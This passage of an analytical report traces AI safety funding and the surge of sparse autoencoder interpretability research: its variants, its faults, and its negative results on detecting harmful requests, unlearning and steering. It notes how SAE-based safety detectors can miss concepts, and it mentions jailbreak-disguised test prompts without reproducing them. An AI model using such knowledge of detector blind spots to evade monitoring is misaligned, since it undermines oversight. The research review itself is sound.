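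The sums have also grown. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. A grant of that size can produce a research surge simply by paying for staff. Coefficient Giving treats the dollar figures as a proxy for how many good opportunities it is finding, but they don't measure what researchers discovered with the money.

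### After the program, or because of it?

The effect of a program is the difference between the research that followed it and the research that would have happened anyway, but only the research that followed can be observed. OpenAI released its weak-to-strong paper and announced its grants in the same month, so either could have caused a later rise in papers.

Some of the early follow-ups cannot have depended on the money. OpenAI announced the grants on 14 December 2023, accepted applications until 18 February 2024, and promised to reply within four weeks of that deadline (Aschenbrenner, 2023, *Superalignment Fast Grants*). *Vision Superalignment* came out in February 2024, too early for a funded project. *Super(ficial)-alignment* acknowledges support from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and a Beijing program, and does not mention OpenAI. The announcement may still have influenced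 this work by showing that a famous laboratory took the topic seriously. But OpenAI's own paper also showed that, and it included an experiment that anyone with a small and a large model could imitate. The hope of a job at such a laboratory would also have drawn people to the topic.

The best evidence that programs change what people work on comes from funders and grantees. The grantmaker who wrote about the technical safety team recalls that Jason Gross once asked for $10,000 for computing. After several conversations, he and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million and went on to found a company that works on proving software correct. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. A colleague adds that many of the researchers the grantmaker funded would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Both claims appeared under a post meant to recruit more grantmakers,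 so they are not neutral, but they are specific enough to take seriously. They also matter for judging the opportunity cost of redundant papers. If a newcomer would otherwise have worked outside alignment, a redundant paper uses some of the field's money and a mentor's time but takes no researcher away from a neglected alignment topic.

Success stories are weaker evidence when the success is more funding. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a fundraising appeal for a program that lets chosen individuals give out grants, argues that a few successes can prove the program's value. Its example is a $143,000 grant in 2023 that helped start the research group Timaeus, which later merged with Resolution, the recipient of the $160 million. Judging risky grants by their rare successes is reasonable, but the evidence of success here is that another funder liked the group, and funders in a small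 field hear the same recommendations.

The programs also overlap, which makes their effects even harder to separate. Ganguli received interpretability funding through Open Philanthropy's earlier call and an award from the Alignment Project, so it would be difficult to credit his later work to one program. Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 for the research projects of the MATS fellowship's winter 2024–25 cohort, and MATS offers a stream with the funder's technical team. Fellows in that stream may pitch neglected work to researchers and draft parts of future calls after consulting outside experts, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. A direction that is popular with mentors and experts could therefore be included in a call, which would then bring those mentors more fellows. It would then make little sense to ask whether the funder or the mentors started the surge.

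UK AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 proposals and funded 60. In a few years, somebody could compare what the funded applicants published with what the 41 shortlisted but unfunded applicants published, and check whether the unfunded group did the same research with other money. Reviewers presumably chose the stronger proposals, so this comparison would somewhat overstate the program's effect, but much less than counting papers before and after the program would.

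Comparing the areas Open Philanthropy starred with those it left unstarred gives a similar test for whole research directions. Suppose papers in the starred areas rose from 20 to 60 a year while papers in the unstarred areas rose from 20 to 45. The stars could then account for about 15 of the 40 extra papers, and the other 25 would probably have come anyway. That estimate would be too high if the grantmakers starred areas that were about to grow for other reasons, and too low if the call also funded much of the growth in the unstarred areas.

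## What the surge of sparse autoencoder research produced

The surge of sparse autoencoder (SAE) research is easier to trace than most, because it began with two papers published almost simultaneously in autumn 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and others wrote one at MATS, under Lee Sharkey's supervision, and Trenton Bricken led the other at Anthropic. Both groups trained SAEs on small language models and found latents that were easier to interpret than single neurons.

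The idea was older than that, and neuroscientists had long used the technique. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, mentions a 2018 paper that made sparse, readable representations of sentences. In 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours about a similar paper from 2021, whose senior author was Yann LeCun. Facebook's AI researchers did not follow it up.

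So the idea was available for at least two years before many researchers worked on it. Defenders of critical mass could argue that a lone team found something good and dropped it because nobody else was building on it. But language models also became far more capable between 2021 and 2023, so the earlier paper may have appeared before many people had a reason to care.

Anthropic's paper shows why people got excited about SAEs. The model it studied had only one layer, yet the SAE found things in it that Nanda would not have expected. For example, the model seemed to have a latent for Base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. When the researchers looked more closely, they found three. One was active on digits, after which a letter was likely to come next because of how the tokenizer splits such strings. Another was active on Base64 that encoded ordinary text, but not on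 random characters. Researchers could have found these with a linear probe only if they had already suspected they were there.

The two papers appeared at nearly the same time, which gave other researchers less reason to dismiss the result as a fluke. But the two groups soon overlapped, as Cunningham co-authored the work on a much larger model that Anthropic published the next year.

### How SAEs became a craze

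In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4. Nanda said SAEs commonly have about 100,000 latents, and that the largest he had seen had 12 or 16 million.

One of Anthropic's latents was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can change the strength of such a latent while the model is running. If its direction is d, its present strength is z and they want it to be z′, they replace the activation h with

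h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

Anthropic set the strength very high and let the public talk to the result, Golden Gate Claude, which brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question. It listed the bridge as an ingredient when someone asked for a spaghetti recipe. Nanda loved the demonstration but pointed out that it might have been impossible to make a Statue of Liberty Claude the same way. The public saw one success and could not tell how often the method failed.

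Nanda called the result "a bit of a craze in the field for most of 2024". He said mechanistic interpretability as a whole attracts people because the subject is fascinating, newcomers can start without much computing power, and several of its researchers publicise their work well. News of results also spreads through Twitter, where most people read the first post of a thread and miss the caveats in the later ones. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that this wider field had grown from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in five years.

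Nanda does not credit a grant program with the craze, but mentoring clearly contributed. He takes about eight MATS fellows every six months, too few to explain the growth in numbers, but some of them worked on well-known SAE papers, and one of the two original papers also came out of MATS. The fellowship therefore helped start the direction before it was popular, even if fellowships also send newcomers to whatever is already popular, as critics say.

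### New variants

The work that followed consisted largely of new SAE variants, studies of the SAE's faults, and tools for other people to use. Many of the early variants addressed shrinkage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, explains that the usual sparsity penalty grows with a latent's activation. The SAE can therefore lower its loss by understating the activation of a latent that is clearly present.

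For a single latent with a direction of length 1 and a true strength of s, the activation z that minimises the training loss (s − z)² + αz is s − α/2. If α is 0.4, a latent with a true strength of 2 gets an activation of 1.8, and one with a true strength below 0.2 gets an activation of zero.

The Gated SAE, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, uses one set of weights to determine whether a latent is active and another to determine how strongly, so the pressure to use few latents no longer weakens the ones that remain active. The same group's JumpReLU SAE instead gives each latent a threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting those below it to zero.

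Gated and JumpReLU SAEs are closely related. Let a = w·h + b be the number that the SAE computes for a latent before it sets anything to zero. In a Gated SAE, the latent is active if a second sum, w′·h + b′, is positive. If w′ = w, this condition becomes a > b − b′, which is a threshold on a. A JumpReLU SAE is therefore roughly a Gated SAE with its two sets of weights merged.

OpenAI's TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each token, with k commonly between 32 and 150. This avoids shrinkage and the need to tune α. However, every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much the model is representing at that point. BatchTopK, by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda, fixes this by applying the limit to a whole training batch, so the number of latents can vary between tokens.

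Suppose a batch has two tokens. The first token's latents have values of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, and the second's have values of 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. With k = 2, TopK keeps each token's two largest values, which are 5 and 4 for the first and 2 and 0.4 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the whole batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2. The first token therefore keeps three latents and the second keeps one, because BatchTopK drops the 0.4, which may be noise.

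After training, BatchTopK switches to a fixed threshold, as in a JumpReLU SAE, so that a token's latents do not depend on the other tokens in the batch.

### What researchers found wrong with SAEs

Some faults concern what the latents mean. One is feature splitting, in which a single latent in a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active on "bank" in both its financial and geographical senses. In a larger SAE, it may split usefully into one latent for investment banks and another for river banks, or it may split into latents that detect the word "bank" in any context, which tell a researcher very little. Either way, the concepts that a researcher finds in a model depend partly on the SAE's size.

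Feature absorption, which David Chanin, Joseph Bloom and others described, is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. Nanda gives the example of a text with 100 words that begin with E, 10 of which are "elephant". An SAE with one latent for "begins with E" and another for "elephant" would activate the first 100 times and the second 10 times, for a total of 110. But "elephant" always begins with E, so the SAE can include that information in the elephant latent and leave the general one inactive for that word. It then needs only 100 latent activations to reconstruct the model's activations equally well.

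The SAE has become sparser, but its "begins with E" latent now misses a tenth of the words it appears to detect. In the same way, a latent for male scientists could miss Einstein and Feynman if they have their own latents. A latent for dangerous requests could also fail this way, and it would tend to miss the kinds of request that are common enough to get their own latents.

Researchers can look for absorption by training a linear probe for the concept a latent seems to represent. If the probe responds to a word but the latent does not, and another active latent has a direction similar to the probe's, absorption is the likely reason. Measuring how often this happens takes experiments, but the basic argument for expecting it requires only the loss function. Researchers could have made that argument in 2023, before thousands of hours were spent lowering that loss.

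The diagnosis led to a remedy. In the Matryoshka SAE, by Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and two co-authors, the latents form nested groups, like Russian dolls, and each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If the "begins with E" latent is in the smallest group and the "elephant" latent is not, that group has to reconstruct the activation without the "elephant" latent, so the "begins with E" latent has to stay active. Nanda, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that this seemed to reduce absorption and similar problems substantially.

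SAEs are also unstable. If researchers train the same kind of SAE twice on the same data, starting from different random weights, often fewer than half of the latents match, according to Barez and colleagues. Latents that are frequently active and have a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rarely active ones vary a lot. This is a problem for safety work, where the concept of interest may well be rare. A researcher who finds a latent for deception in one SAE should check whether it appears in others, but training several SAEs takes several times as much compute.

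Critics would probably find these studies of faults the hardest part of the surge to call redundant. Anyone who uses an SAE can learn from them which conclusions to distrust, and the findings apply to thousands of latents that other people have already trained.

### Tools for everyone else, and what they cost

Training an SAE on a large model takes more computing power than most newcomers have. Google DeepMind therefore trained a collection of JumpReLU SAEs on its open model Gemma 2 and released them as Gemma Scope. Another group released Llama Scope, a similar collection for a Meta model. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people look up the texts that activate a latent and turn latents up or down without writing code.

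Nanda estimated that Gemma Scope took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computation as training GPT-3. That much computation is modest for today's large models, but interpretability research had almost never used so much. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI had used even more in some of their papers.

If an activation consists of 3,000 numbers at two bytes each, storing the activations for a billion tokens takes 6 terabytes at one point in the model. Saving them at three points in each of 40 layers takes 720 terabytes, or 7.2 petabytes for ten billion tokens. A team that wants SAEs for several models can easily need more.

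Other researchers can reuse trained SAEs at very little cost, and the more researchers who do, the easier the expense of training them is to justify. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, at least 64 of the 138 studies used or compared existing SAEs and did not mainly aim to build a new kind, which suggests that reuse was common. The tools also helped people who doubted the method. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma Scope SAEs and found Neuronpedia convenient for spotting problems in their data. Without good free SAEs, they would have had to train their own, and a defender of SAEs could have blamed a poor result on poor training.

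This is better evidence for critical mass than the number of papers, but it supports a fairly modest version of the idea. Nanda's well-equipped team built Gemma Scope without needing hundreds of colleagues, and released it to make good SAE research easier for the many researchers outside the team. Twenty outside researchers might have justified a smaller release, but two would probably not have justified any.

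The surge also produced a benchmark, SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen and others. It compares SAEs on several kinds of test, including downstream tasks, so people who propose a new variant can measure more than sparsity and reconstruction. It appeared in 2025, when all five variants described above already existed or were about to be published.

### Whether the work accumulated

The variants did build on one another, as defenders of surges would expect. JumpReLU simplifies the Gated design, BatchTopK relaxes TopK and uses a threshold taken from JumpReLU, and Matryoshka was designed to address a fault that other researchers had diagnosed. Someone who started in 2025 could avoid problems that had puzzled Cunningham and Bricken.

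Researchers also checked one another's methods. A common problem is that some latents never activate, and these dead latents can make up 10 to 50 percent of a poorly tuned SAE. Anthropic first dealt with this by resampling, which gives dead latents new starting weights, and later proposed ghost grads. Early in the surge, Google DeepMind reported in a progress update that ghost grads did worse than resampling in its tests. The team found a correction that made the two about equal, but saw no compelling reason to switch. It also tried several of the training improvements in Anthropic's February update and adopted only one.

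That replication was useful and happened within months, but it was of training tricks. Barez and colleagues say that researchers propose new SAE variants faster than anyone studies and replicates the existing ones, and that few comparisons properly account for the instability of SAEs. If a new variant scores two points higher than an old one, but retraining the old one from different random weights can change its score by three points, the higher score is little evidence that the new design is better.

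It is also unclear how much of this accumulation needed a large number of researchers. Rajamanoharan, who works on Nanda's team, led the papers on the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and Nanda co-wrote those on BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Four of the five variants therefore came from one team and the people around it. Researchers who talk every week can build on each other's work without hundreds of others in the field. Danchev's results on drugs and genes give reason to be cautious about claims from such tightly connected groups.

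Research can build on earlier work without getting closer to its goal. Most of these variants reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity (number of active latents). If that is a good measure of progress, SAEs that score better on it should also do better on downstream tasks.

Newer sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mostly did not perform better on downstream tasks. Barez and colleagues cite SAEBench as evidence that gains in sparsity and reconstruction do not reliably improve downstream performance. Kantamneni and colleagues read the benchmark the same way, since newer variants were not consistently better than older ones on most of its downstream tasks. In their own tests, which used SAE latents to classify texts, any improvement over time was marginal at best and not statistically significant.

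Even measures closely related to reconstruction sometimes give conflicting results. Lamsiyah and colleagues note in their survey that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. But results were mixed when researchers compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU by putting the reconstructed activations back into a small Gemma model and measuring how much worse it predicted text.

Tests on artificial data suggest one reason why progress was hard to judge. Researchers generate activations from directions they have chosen, then check whether an SAE recovers them. The survey describes a test with 128 true directions, in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of them with k set to 20 but only 23.4 percent with k set to 50. Group Bias Adaptation, a method that assumes different latents are active with different frequencies, recovered all of them when its assumptions about those frequencies were right and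 3.9 percent when they were wrong. On a real model nobody knows the true directions, or whether there are any, so a researcher could be using a bad setting without any sign of it. Real activations may behave differently from artificial ones, however.

Matryoshka is a partial exception to the criticism because it tackles a fault that affects what people can do with a latent. Only 8 of the survey's 138 studies changed how an SAE allocates its sparsity or separates the choice of latents from their strength, while at least 22 changed how latents relate to one another, for instance by arranging them in hierarchies. This doesn't support the idea that most SAE papers adjusted the same two terms of the same loss. But the survey wasn't meant to cover the whole field, and it includes a lot of work published after the surge. The best-known SAE papers of 2024 focused on better reconstruction more often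 than the surveyed studies did.

### What the first six months taught Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's team took up SAEs because they might provide a readable description of any activation, which would have made much of interpretability easier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that in the first six months after Anthropic's original paper, until about spring 2024, it learned little about whether SAEs could do this. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it made significant tactical errors.

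The team solved some basic problems. For example, it showed that SAEs still worked when applied to the largest models. It also found designs with lower reconstruction error, but could not say what the lower error meant. Perfect reconstruction was never realistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

A high score on loss recovered, a common measure of SAE quality, doesn't guarantee that an SAE captures the information researchers need. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0, rises to 10.0 if researchers delete the activations at one layer, and is 2.2 if they replace them with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE has then recovered 7.8 of the 8.0 points, or 97.5 percent. A better SAE that lowers the loss to 2.1 recovers 98.75 percent, which halves the remaining error. But if the information about deception is in the part that is still missing, neither SAE will help anyone find it.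 Nanda called a figure of 90 percent "kind of meaningless when you stare at it" for the same reason.

The team believes it would have made much faster progress if it had judged SAEs by what people could do with them. It learned far more when it tested them on such tasks, including that SAEs are good at finding things nobody was looking for and less good when researchers already know what they want to find.

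The team made this judgement in hindsight, in a document that urges other researchers to adopt the team's new approach. But the team also admits that it used its own time badly, which organisations do not often do in print. The judgement is also consistent with Google DeepMind's goals during the surge, which were scaling and basic science. Neither goal required anyone to find out whether SAEs were useful for something else.

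Some good researchers disagree about the remedy. Jack Lindsey leads a small interpretability team at Anthropic that Google DeepMind considers unusually successful at exploratory work. He uses concrete tasks to confirm a finding at the end, but is wary of letting them guide the research. If he is right, testing every idea on downstream tasks from the first week might have led researchers to abandon SAEs before Anthropic found the three kinds of Base64. That is a good argument for leaving a few teams free to explore in 2023, but a weaker one for having a whole field improve reconstruction through 2024, by which time anyone could have tried SAEs on a real task.

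## The tests that turned out badly, and how fast they came

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting requests with harmful intent, which they chose partly because they thought SAEs might have an advantage there. A linear probe uses every number in an activation, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE latents has fewer ways of doing this. If those latents match real concepts, such as danger or violence, the probe should work better on requests unlike those it was trained on.

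### Harmful requests in new disguises

The team took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, two public collections of prompts. It disguised some of the harmful requests with jailbreaks and made others innocuous by adding an instruction, such as one asking only how many words the request contains. This gave 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different collections and used two jailbreaks and two innocuous instructions that the probes had never seen. Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder.

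The probes read the activations of Gemma 2 9B at layer 20. The team scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones, where it put roughly one pair in a thousand in the wrong order.

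Probes that used a single latent did worse than this. Probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap, but a small one generally remained. They were almost perfect on familiar requests and lost more performance on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. A small gap matters at this level because a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 misorders ten times as many pairs as one with 0.999.

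To give the SAEs a fair chance, the team trained the Gemma Scope SAEs further on chats, since they had not learned from the model's own conversations. That clearly improved the single-latent probes, but not enough. The team also fitted linear probes to the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. Performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the extra training. So the SAE was losing some of the information that a detector needs, mainly on unfamiliar requests.

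The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect, because the linear probe benefited from a discovery made with an SAE. While looking through the latents that best separated the two collections, the team noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so the team removed this and similar differences before comparing the methods. The team thought it could probably have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

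Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the SAE worked correctly and the linear probe found a useful mixture of many concepts. Or Gemma may represent it as a single concept that the SAE failed to learn.

A latent may also match the right concept but miss many examples of it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then checked whether the latent responded to them. Of 1,347 latents in a large SAE that seemed easy to interpret, only 82 (6 percent) responded to no more than half of the new texts. But the researchers had already excluded almost four fifths of the 10,000 latents they sampled, including the rarely active ones, and rare concepts are often the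 ones that matter for safety. They also found that latents in wider SAEs were less sensitive on average.

### A hundred and thirteen other tasks

A single task might suit SAEs badly, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising whether a headline appeared on the front page. Kantamneni and colleagues were most interested in conditions that make it hard to train an ordinary probe: few examples, far more examples of one answer than the other, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts.

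With so many SAEs to try, some will beat a baseline by luck. If 20 useless probes each have a 5 percent chance of beating it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing methods without using the test data. They picked the best of five standard methods on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. If SAEs are useful, the test score should go up.

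With plenty of clean data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, it chose SAE probes more often, but the average score still did not improve meaningfully. For wrong labels and new kinds of text, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with a linear one. The SAE probe was no better with wrong labels and often worse on new kinds of text.

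One of the failures involved a latent that responded to the phrase "living room". It had an AUROC of 0.99 at recognising English sentences that contained the phrase. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latent was much closer to a detector for two English words than to a representation of living rooms, which is what someone reading its description might have thought it was.

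Kantamneni and colleagues also looked into an October 2024 report by Anthropic researchers that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at a biology-related task. The Anthropic researchers had used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When they switched to the highest value, SAE probes won 19.6 percent of comparisons, up from 2.2 percent. But the baseline still used only the last token. Once they gave it a way to weigh all the tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7 percent, which meant that more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline.

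The SAEs did help find some labelling errors. In a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent repeatedly conflicted with the labels. The majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels they checked. On those disputed sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe. The researchers later found that they could also use the linear probe to find the errors, so they did not count this as something only an SAE could do.

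### Forgetting and steering

The other tests involved changing what a model does. In October 2024, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy used SAEs for unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. They held latents related to bioweapons at fixed values. Kantamneni and colleagues describe the method as less effective than the baselines, while Lamsiyah and colleagues describe mixed results on several topics at once. Later researchers added a component that controls when to intervene, to leave the model alone on ordinary requests. Any resulting improvement may come from the timing of the intervention rather than the quality of the latents.

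*AxBench* (Wu et al., January 2025) reported that even simple baselines beat SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's activations to bring a chosen concept into its answers. A language model wrote the benchmark's examples, some of which were ordinary answers while others included a given concept.

This result has since become less secure. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated SAEs. When they used labelled data to choose and describe the latents, SAEs came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. They call their paper a partial rebuttal, which seems right. Their results suggest that good steering latents exist and that the earlier way of choosing them was poor. But their method needs labels, and one of the main attractions of SAEs was that they didn't need any.

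Another steering comparison, from January 2026, went against SAEs as AxBench had. Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, tried to make models answer in a chosen language, where success is fairly easy to check. They used 70 questions in each of 32 languages. Software measured F, the share of answers in the right language, and a language model rated R, how relevant the answers were. The overall score is

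S = 2FR / (F + R)

If all the answers are in the right language but R is only 0.25, S is 0.4, so a method can't score well by producing fluent nonsense.

For the simplest method, the researchers averaged the model's activations separately on text in the source language and in the target language, then added the difference to its activations while it answered. This scored 84.5 out of 100 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model. Taking the same kind of difference between SAE codes and converting it back to activations scored 42.3. Telling the model which language to use scored about 67. Steering along the direction of a linear probe scored 48.6, so linear probes, which outperform SAEs at detection, were only slightly better at steering.

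Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against blaming the SAE for the whole gap of 42.2 points. The direct method worked at layer 20 and the SAE method at layer 25, and SAEs were available for only some layers. The strength of the push may also have differed. Because Gurgurov and colleagues put the SAE's reconstruction error back after the edit, both methods come down to adding a fixed vector v to the activation:

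h′ = h + αv

For the direct method, v has length 1. For the SAE method, v is the decoded difference between the codes, and its length can differ. Both methods used an α of 5, so one may have pushed harder than the other, and the researchers found that later layers need a harder push. But they report each method at its best setting, so strength is less likely to explain much of the gap.

### What random models and random latents score

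A more basic worry is that SAEs might get good scores even when there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this with the random-weights test that Adebayo and colleagues had used on saliency maps. They trained SAEs on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They then had a language model describe what activated each latent, and measured how well each description predicted that latent's activity.

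In many settings, the common scores were similar for trained and random models, but they did not measure how the SAEs' latents differed. Latents in the random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas.

Anthropic had run a version of this check in 2023, and its one-layer model scored clearly better than a random one. Heap and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed as models grew. So the early researchers did run the standard check, but on a small model, and other people then trusted the scores on much larger ones.

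In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, trained the rest, and compared it with a fully trained SAE. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.69 against 0.72 on classification with single latents. In causal editing, researchers change latents so that the model, for example, places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French. The restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on this test, against 0.72.

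These figures make random latents look better than they are. The closest matches came mostly from SAEs whose latents started at random but could move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. That leaves plenty of room for learning, because such a latent can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to its starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When the researchers froze the directions completely, the SAE explained 58 percent of the variance in the activations, against 85 percent for a fully trained one, and its editing score was also clearly lower. Only the classification score stayed about the same, and with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match almost any topic by chance.

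Their experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them the most frequently active ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. In an easier version, where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while its successor BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

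SAEBench, the standard benchmark, was meant to improve evaluation. Chanin (2026) audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two. Those two measure how well someone can change a classifier's behaviour by removing latents. At some settings, SAEs scored worse on them the longer they trained. At one setting, scores for the same SAE varied so much between random seeds that two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. The average score was only 0.094.

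This weakens part of the case against SAEs. People had cited SAEBench as evidence that newer designs were no better at downstream tasks, but an unreliable test can hide real progress. However, Chanin found that the most reliable test was built from the 113 tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, who had not found a significant improvement over time either. Their study therefore also gave the field its best test. Even this test could not reliably distinguish variants of the same design, which are what many SAE papers compare.

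### An objection from Sam Marks

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs to remove a gender bias from a classifier, thought the probing experiments tested the wrong claim. In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, he reproduced a discussion from X in which he had argued that even if a perfect SAE split every activation into readable concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary one. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and a fairer test of interpretability would let a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones the probe may use.

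Neel Nanda replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have been happy if SAEs had done only slightly worse than probes, but he thought a major gap meant that they had failed to find the right concepts. He stressed that this experiment was only one reason he had changed his mind. Several other practical tests had failed, researchers kept finding faults in SAEs, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He agreed that the choice of tasks could have been substantially better.

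Marks is probably right about what the experiment can prove. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar requests, and Kantamneni and colleagues admit that the true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage. Nanda's point about the gap is also weaker than it sounds, because most of the gap closed once the probe could use five latents. But he is still right that anyone who wants to catch harmful requests today should use the linear probe, whatever the reason for its success.

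Marks also thought that some of these results should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. A linear probe used only as a classifier explains nothing about the model, so a task that such a probe can do does not require interpretability, with or without SAEs. He expects interpretability to be most useful where nobody can collect examples that isolate the behaviour they are worried about. For example, it may be hard to find cases that distinguish a model that says what it believes from one that says what it thinks people believe.

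Marks meant his own demonstration to resemble such a case. He removed a classifier's reliance on gender without using examples labelled by gender. Somebody later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than he had thought and was less confident that the method would work on harder ones, but he didn't think the finding refuted the general argument.

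### Four results, or fewer

Besides their own experiment, Smith and colleagues relied on three parallel projects: Kantamneni and colleagues' probing study, Farrell's unlearning experiments and Wu's work on steering. How much these projects added depends on how independent they were.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is an even chance that SAEs are broadly useful. A useful tool can still fail a given test, so let the chance of a negative result be 0.5 if SAEs are useful and 0.9 if they are not. After n independent negative results, the probability that SAEs are useful is

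P = 0.5ⁿ / (0.5ⁿ + 0.9ⁿ)

One negative result lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.36. This modest change fits the team's statement that its own experiment would not have been enough. Four independent negative results lower it to 0.09. But if the other three were bound to come out the same way as the first, they add no information and the probability stays at 0.36.

The real case is somewhere in between. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies, and Arthur Conmy worked on the DeepMind study and the unlearning experiments. The answer depends on which results someone counts as separate, as the table shows.

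| How to count the four negative results | Separate results | Probability that SAEs are broadly useful |
|---|---|---|
| All four depend fully on one another | 1 | 0.36 |
| Studies that share an author count as one, steering separately | 2 | 0.24 |
| The two probing studies count as one, unlearning and steering separately | 3 | 0.15 |
| All four are independent | 4 | 0.09 |

Shared authors are only one source of dependence between the two probing studies. If Marks is right that sparse probing is a poor test of SAEs, both studies have that weakness, and they would have it even if they had no authors in common. Both also relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs, although Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results with SAEs that another group had trained on a Llama model.

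On the other hand, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and Conmy had helped to build Gemma Scope, so any bias they shared would more likely have favoured SAEs. Their results went against what they had hoped for, which makes the overlap less worrying than in Danchev's drug studies, where researchers may have been reluctant to contradict their own earlier papers.

Under the same assumptions, a positive result has a chance of 0.5 if SAEs are useful and 0.1 if they are not, so one convincing success after four independent failures would raise the probability that SAEs are useful from 0.09 to 0.32. That is why the lack of good positive results worried Smith and colleagues more than any one failure. If someone accepts the rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen and drops the steering result, three independent failures remain and the probability is 0.15.

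All these numbers depend on the guess that a broadly useful tool would fail half of its tests. With a failure rate of 0.7, four independent negative results would lower the probability only to 0.27. Much of the remaining disagreement about SAEs is about this failure rate, because Marks and others think researchers often chose tasks on which even a good SAE would fail.

### Whether the crowd made the verdict fast

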